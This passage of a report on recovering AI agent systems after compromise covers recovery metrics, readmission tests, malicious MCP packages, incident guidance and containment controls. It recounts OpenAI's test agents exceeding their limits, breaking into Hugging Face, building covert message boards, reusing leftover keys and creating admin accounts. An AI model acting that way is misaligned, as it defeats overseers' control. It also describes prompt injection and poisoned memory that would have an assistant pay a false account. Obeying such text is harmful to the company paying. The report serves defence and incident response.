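Few researchers have measured recovery, even though many designs include it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found that the field concentrates more on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and called rollback "the rarest capability". They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 683 papers, finding little evidence on repairing descendants or on testing agents after they resume learning.

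An operator can measure a recovery in three ways. The figures in the following examples are invented.

Recovery time is the time from the start of quarantine until a tested function is back in use. Suppose the manufacturer isolates the supplier collection at 9:00 on Monday. Payments to unaffected suppliers resume at 11:00, Norvale payments resume at 9:00 on Tuesday, and supplier searches resume at 9:00 on Friday. The recovery times are 2, 24 and 96 hours, and an average would hide the long wait for searches. Recovery time excludes the three weeks before anyone noticed the page.

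Work lost is the share of sound work that the recovery discards or makes someone redo:

work lost = sound work discarded or redone / all sound work at risk

Suppose 40 drafts are waiting. The assistant wrote 12 of them with the planted page in context, and three of those 12 name account 7731, so the other 37 are sound.

| Response | Sound drafts discarded or redone | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Return the assistant to Friday's checkpoint | 37 | 100% |
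| Redo all 12 tainted drafts | 9 | 24% |
| Check the 12 by hand and redo the three bad ones | 0 | 0% |

The last option takes a clerk an hour at five minutes per check. It would be much less attractive with 1,200 tainted drafts.

Recovery success is the share of tasks that end correctly after the repair, counting only tasks the system can complete when there is no fault. Sah and colleagues exclude the other tasks so that a weak agent's ordinary failures don't lower its recovery score. In their main study, the agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 trials without the fault and recovered in 1,124 of those, a success rate of 47%. Dividing by all 2,880 trials would have given 39%.

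For the purchasing system, the operator could first run 50 test invoices on a clean copy. If the clean copy handles 45 correctly and the repaired system pays 42 of those 45 correctly, exactly once each, recovery success is 42 out of 45, or 93%. Wang and colleagues' results show why the operator should repeat the test later. If four of the 42 go wrong when the test is repeated after a week, lasting success is 38 out of 45, or 84%.

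### What would justify readmission

If the planted page is gone, an operator who replays the original attack before readmitting a component will see it fail, because the assistant can no longer read the page. The replay therefore doesn't test whether the crawler would accept a similar page later. Restoring the page in a test copy of the system is a better check, but it still tests only one wording of the attack and one route into the system.

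*Bad Memory* found that models may refuse to carry out a malicious instruction but leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model may follow it. After each test, the operator should therefore search the memory for account 7731 and for claims that Norvale has changed banks, even if the model's answer was harmless.

A better set of tests would vary the attack, for example by changing the wording, moving the claim from a document to a tool's reply or another agent's summary, or planting it in one session and asking about Norvale in the next. If 60 such variants all fail, the true success rate is below about 5% at the 95% confidence level, provided the variants are independent and resemble what an attacker would try. However, a real attacker can keep trying until something works. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but a recovery has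 to cover every place where the influence could become active again.

No tested standard for readmission appears to exist. The following requirements are a suggestion based on the failures above.

| Component | What to establish first | Test before return |
|---|---|---|
| Document feed | How the page got in, whether that route is closed, and who contributed each remaining page | Rerun last month's questions in a test copy with and without the feed, and have staff review every answer that changes. |
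| Tool version | Who made the bad change, and how the new code, description and parameters differ from the last good version | Give the model invented invoices with unusual supplier names, and look for those names in every outgoing call. |
| Agent | That its memory comes only from unaffected or repaired sources, and that it has new credentials | Run varied attacks over several sessions, then let it work for a week without passing its output to the payment agent. |

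The tool test can miss a server that behaves well until a certain date arrives or a certain customer appears, and the feed test can miss a false account for a supplier nobody asked about last month. Each test must also include ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refuses every question about Norvale would pass all the attack tests.

The operator can limit the remaining risk by returning the component in stages. The manufacturer might first let the assistant use the directory only for product questions, and still require a telephone call before any payment to a changed account. The operator should repeat the attack tests after a few weeks of normal use, since the assistant will have written new memories and summaries by then. If account 7731 reappears, the operator can use the copies from the first step to help determine whether it came from a new page or from something the repair missed.

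## Incident reports and published response guidance

Companies' incident reports can show what responders noticed, cut off and missed during a real attack. Responders have to work with incomplete information, whereas researchers who stage an attack know where they planted the poison and can repeat the test. Incident reports can't show how common the attacks are or how often a response works, because companies choose what to publish. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, first acknowledged one of the cases below on 23 July 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code compromised*. That case became widely known because the attacker contacted journalists, and a quieter attacker might have left no public record.

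### A mail tool that copied every email

In September 2025, somebody published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let agents send mail through Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, but Postmark was not involved in it. The package worked as advertised for 15 versions. In version 1.0.16, its developer added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server.

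ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If these dates are right, the developer built up the clean record in about two days, so the number of earlier versions would have been weak evidence of reliability. ThaiCERT also reports more than 1,643 downloads, but some may have been repeated or automated, so the figure doesn't show how many companies had email stolen.

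The security firm Koi discovered the copying. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* reports that the package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer. Users still had to remove their own copies and replace any credentials that might have leaked. Their agents lost the mail tool, although Postmark's real service kept working. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) listed the package on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. A company that waited a week before accepting updates would have installed that release two days before Snyk's warning.

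The server's own code copied the emails, so the attack did not need to inject instructions for the model to follow. A hash of the tool's description would not have revealed the new line of code. The assistant's log would probably have shown an ordinary email to the right person, so an operator would have had a better chance of finding the extra recipient in the mail provider's records.

### Malicious code in an official extension

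Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor VS Code. AWS reports that an attacker used an access token to add malicious code to the extension's public source repository, and that the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and then released version 1.85.0. Revoking the credentials first makes sense, since an attacker with a working token could have put the code back.

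The code ran whenever the editor started the extension and was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line program, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A syntax error made the call fail, so the code changed nothing on customers' systems. Because the attacker's mistake prevented the harm, the case is little evidence of whether AWS's response would have contained a working attack.

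AWS writes that it acted immediately after it identified the code, but this doesn't show how long the code had been in circulation before anyone noticed. The new release did not change copies already on users' machines, and INCIBE advises in its record taking every installation of 1.84.0 out of use. A company that had pinned 1.84.0 would have kept the malicious version until somebody changed the pin. The disruption was probably small for everyone else, because a clean version was available.

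### Packages that act during installation

Some malicious packages act before any model reads a tool description. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an npm package called mcp-server-postgres. The package imitated the official MCP server for Postgres by using that server's name without the publisher's prefix. Installing it ran a script that sent details about the computer to an outside address.

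OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* describes a similar imitation of the server for Supabase, another database service. Its script sent the computer's name, operating system and current folder, among other details. The receiving address included the words "canary-log", so somebody may have been measuring how many people would make the mistake rather than preparing a theft, but the record alone isn't enough to confirm this.

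Removing such a tool from the host's list comes too late to stop the script. The operator has to isolate the computer that installed the package and find out what else the script could have read there.

Malicious packages can also spread themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists these package worms among the mechanisms that have caused real-world incidents. If a worm or a malicious skill changes a coding agent's settings, deleting the package or skill does not undo the changes. The operator would need to compare the settings with a copy saved before the installation.

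The paper grades its evidence to separate laboratory demonstrations from real incidents. As of 5 August 2026, it had found no public case in which a hidden instruction lay dormant in many agents, was later triggered and caused large-scale destruction. Each of these elements has occurred separately, which justifies preparing for the combination but doesn't show how likely it is.

### How OpenAI's agents rebuilt a message board

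The most detailed public record of a failed isolation comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and they broke the limits OpenAI had set while looking for ways to pass it. Although this was not a prompt injection, it is relevant because OpenAI took a shared component offline, cleaned it and returned it to service, and the problem came back within days.

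OpenAI had intended many of these agents to work separately, but they installed software from the same package repository. In May, the agents began using the repository to leave messages for each other. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board. |
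| 27 June | An alert led responders to the board. On-call staff advised that the test run didn't need to stop. |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from the agents made the repository unavailable. |
| 5 July | Responders took the repository offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |
| 8 July | Agents created a new message board in the rebuilt repository. |
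| 19–20 July | After another alert, responders stopped the tests, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the family of models mainly responsible. It found one more saved version on 29 July. |

Rebuilding the repository erased the first message board as a side effect. The people leading the response on 5 July didn't know how important the board was. They treated the incident as a break-in to the repository, so they fixed the weakness they had found and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Those repairs were reasonable for a break-in, but they didn't stop the next agents from finding another way to leave messages.

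Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the new board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Many came from batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, when the board already existed, so stopping the first agents would have left their messages for later ones to read.

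Cleaning the repository could not remove what the models had learned. The model mainly responsible for rebuilding the board had trained during the weeks when agents could use the earlier one. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during one training run that contributed to that model. This suggests that OpenAI needed to isolate the model as well as the repository, though it doesn't prove that training caused the agents to rebuild the board.

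On 19 July, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the repository and used them to regain administrator access. An operator who revokes a credential should also look for anything that could create a new one.

Zhan and colleagues cite the incident as a reason for systems like Airlock. They argue that a shared message board has no separate permissions for each task and no record of who read what, so operators can only stop one agent or stop everything. That fits OpenAI's difficulties, but Zhan and colleagues' own system might not have contained these agents, because it assumes that agents don't try to evade its controls.

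### What the two isolations cost OpenAI

The first isolation interrupted cybersecurity tests for about two days. In the second, which was much wider, OpenAI blocked the test from running, initially denied outside network access to all workloads in that research environment, and removed the package repository from it. OpenAI also locked away the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and later stopped training and running models derived from that model.

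These measures delayed training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests needed approval before restarting. OpenAI says customer products kept working. An earlier, narrower cutoff might have been less disruptive, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, describing several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

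The account of the isolation comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers to check key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. METR's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR's report is therefore good independent evidence of the message board's size, but it can't confirm why staff let the run continue on 27 June or whether the later repairs will work.

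The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether the developer's planned countermeasures address the causes of an incident. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so an operator would still have to decide what to reconnect before the results arrived.

### The recommended order of steps

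The Coalition for Secure AI adapts NIST's general incident guidance to AI systems. Applied to the purchasing system, its sequence would be roughly as follows:

1. Confirm the incident, estimate what it has affected, and put one person in charge.
2. Contain the component that carried the injection.
3. Find and remove the cause, then try to reproduce the attack.
4. Restore functions in stages, with approval and closer monitoring.
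5. Review the response within one to two weeks.

In the coalition's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, and an engineer carries it out. Legal staff advise, and communications staff are told. Agreeing on these roles beforehand would help the manufacturer if a clerk reported account 7731 on a Friday evening, because the engineer would know whom to ask for permission.

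Containment measures depend on the system's design. The coalition lists quarantining the data source for a RAG system, resetting memory and isolating sessions for an assistant with memory, and disabling tools for an agent. The purchasing system combines all three designs, so its operator may need several of these measures.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends preparing graduated measures for each system. Deloitte Italy employees wrote it for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It says a company should be able to withdraw an agent's access to one connector, the link to an outside service or data source, within minutes and without redeploying the whole application. It treats this separately from eradication, which can take longer.

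They also advise operators looking for damage to list everything the compromised session could have reached, including documents, tools and systems that trust its output. In the Norvale case, this would include suppliers whose payments the assistant could have changed, even if the log shows no change. Models used in the investigation may refuse to analyse a malicious text because of their safety training, so Meghnagi and colleagues suggest keeping an alternative model ready in an isolated environment.

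To judge how serious an incident is, they describe a scheme from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. It scores five kinds of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and the highest score becomes the overall score. Suppose the Norvale attack scores as follows:

| Kind of impact | Invented score |
|---|---|
| How well the AI works | 1 |
| Confidentiality and integrity of data | 2 |
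| Availability of the service | 1 |
| Reputation and finances | 4 |
| Effort needed for repair | 3 |

The overall score is 4, although the average is only 2.2. Using the highest score prevents several minor effects from hiding one disastrous payment.

In a post on detecting prompt abuse, Microsoft describes something closer to a continuous programme than an emergency plan. It recommends finding out which AI tools staff use, monitoring their prompts, restricting access, investigating unusual behaviour and continuing to supervise the tools afterwards. In its hypothetical example, a finance analyst opens a link to a trusted news site. The end of the link contains a hidden instruction, and an AI summariser includes the whole link in its prompt.

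The news site never receives that part of the link, so blocking the site would cut off a source that isn't poisoned. The operator needs to find the email that carried the link and stop using the summariser until the tool removes such text. Microsoft's example shows why a response plan has to include finding what carried the text, but the example is hypothetical, so it can't show how well the plan works.

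The advice in these documents is based on professional judgement, with little evidence comparing one response with another. The testbed and repair experiments suggest treating some of it with caution, because disabling one agent can be too narrow a response and resetting a whole memory can destroy too much.

### Copying evidence before or after the cut

The guidance disagrees most clearly on whether to save evidence or stop the component first.

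| Guidance | When to cut | When to save evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI, general advice | After making forensic copies | Before containment |
| Coalition for Secure AI, sample playbook for poisoned memory | As soon as an entry looks suspicious | Analysts receive a memory snapshot and logs after the cut. |
| Microsoft | Before the investigation | Continuously, in audit logs |
| Meghnagi and colleagues | Within minutes, where the system allows it | Continuously, in interaction logs |
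| *SoK*, the survey of attacks on agentic AI | On suspicion | After the first cuts, but before tracing the attack |

The coalition's two recommendations conflict if an operator reads both literally. Its playbook for poisoned memory first suspends access to the suspicious part of the memory and isolates the session. It then sends analysts the snapshot, the logs and the queries that may have planted the entry. Analysts compare the entry with earlier harmless ones before anyone deletes or relabels it.

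The conflict mostly disappears if the operator distinguishes between measures that block data and measures that destroy it. Removing a page from the search index, holding a payment or pausing an agent should leave the evidence intact, provided the software keeps the item and the agent's working memory. The operator can take those measures before copying the evidence. Resetting memory, purging a conversation or rebuilding a server should wait until the copy is complete.

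In the Norvale attack, the operator could first hold the payment queue and disconnect the supplier collection, then copy the collection, the assistant's memory and the logs, and finally clear the false account from memory. Copying everything before holding the queue might take an hour, and the bank could accept another payment within seconds.

A copy is useful only if somebody examines it before the component returns. OpenAI preserved the repository's storage on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, while the leaders of the response still didn't understand the message board. The manufacturer could require an investigator to explain how account 7731 entered the system before anyone reconnects the collection. If that takes too long, a manager can approve a limited return and record the open questions.

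The operator also has to protect the forensic copies. They may contain working credentials, private messages and the injection itself, so no agent should be able to search them. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend strict access controls and limited retention for interaction logs, and the same rules would suit these copies.

### What administrators can switch off

Many companies already have some controls over applications, user accounts and files. The table lists the controls in Microsoft's post, along with the A2A and LangGraph stopping functions that Zhan and colleagues describe. The entries in the last column are mostly inferred from what each control acts on, not from tests.

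| Control | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, with an application blocked | Use of an AI application that the company hasn't approved | Approved applications, and the use of text that the blocked one already produced |
| Microsoft Entra ID Conditional Access | Access to internal resources from tools or devices that the policy excludes | Work that needs no internal resources, such as summarising a public page |
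| A block or permission change in Microsoft Entra ID | Access that depends on the blocked account or removed permission | Other accounts that act on the same false information |
| A data loss prevention policy | File reading or automated file access by AI without authorisation | Injections in files that the AI may read |
| Cancelling a task in A2A | That task | Agents that have already read its output |
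| Interrupting a LangGraph workflow | Further steps in that workflow | Actions that an outside service has already accepted |

None of the Microsoft controls in the table is designed to remove one document from an approved assistant's collection. The default settings could allow every step of the Norvale attack, because the purchasing assistant is an approved application with permission to read the supplier collection, and the payment agent uses a valid account. An administrator could block the payment agent's account if the agent signs in through Entra ID, but this would stop payments to all suppliers.

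The manufacturer needs a switch in its own retrieval software to isolate only the supplier collection. The bank-detail checker and the research agent each need their own switch, and every switch should record who used it.

A company can find gaps in these controls before an attack by rehearsing its response. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, as well as technical drills in which staff test containment and time it. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest rehearsing an injection that uses a RAG system to steal data. The manufacturer could plant a harmless false account number in a test copy, ask an engineer to disconnect its source, then look for the number in new drafts, reopened conversations and the payment queue.
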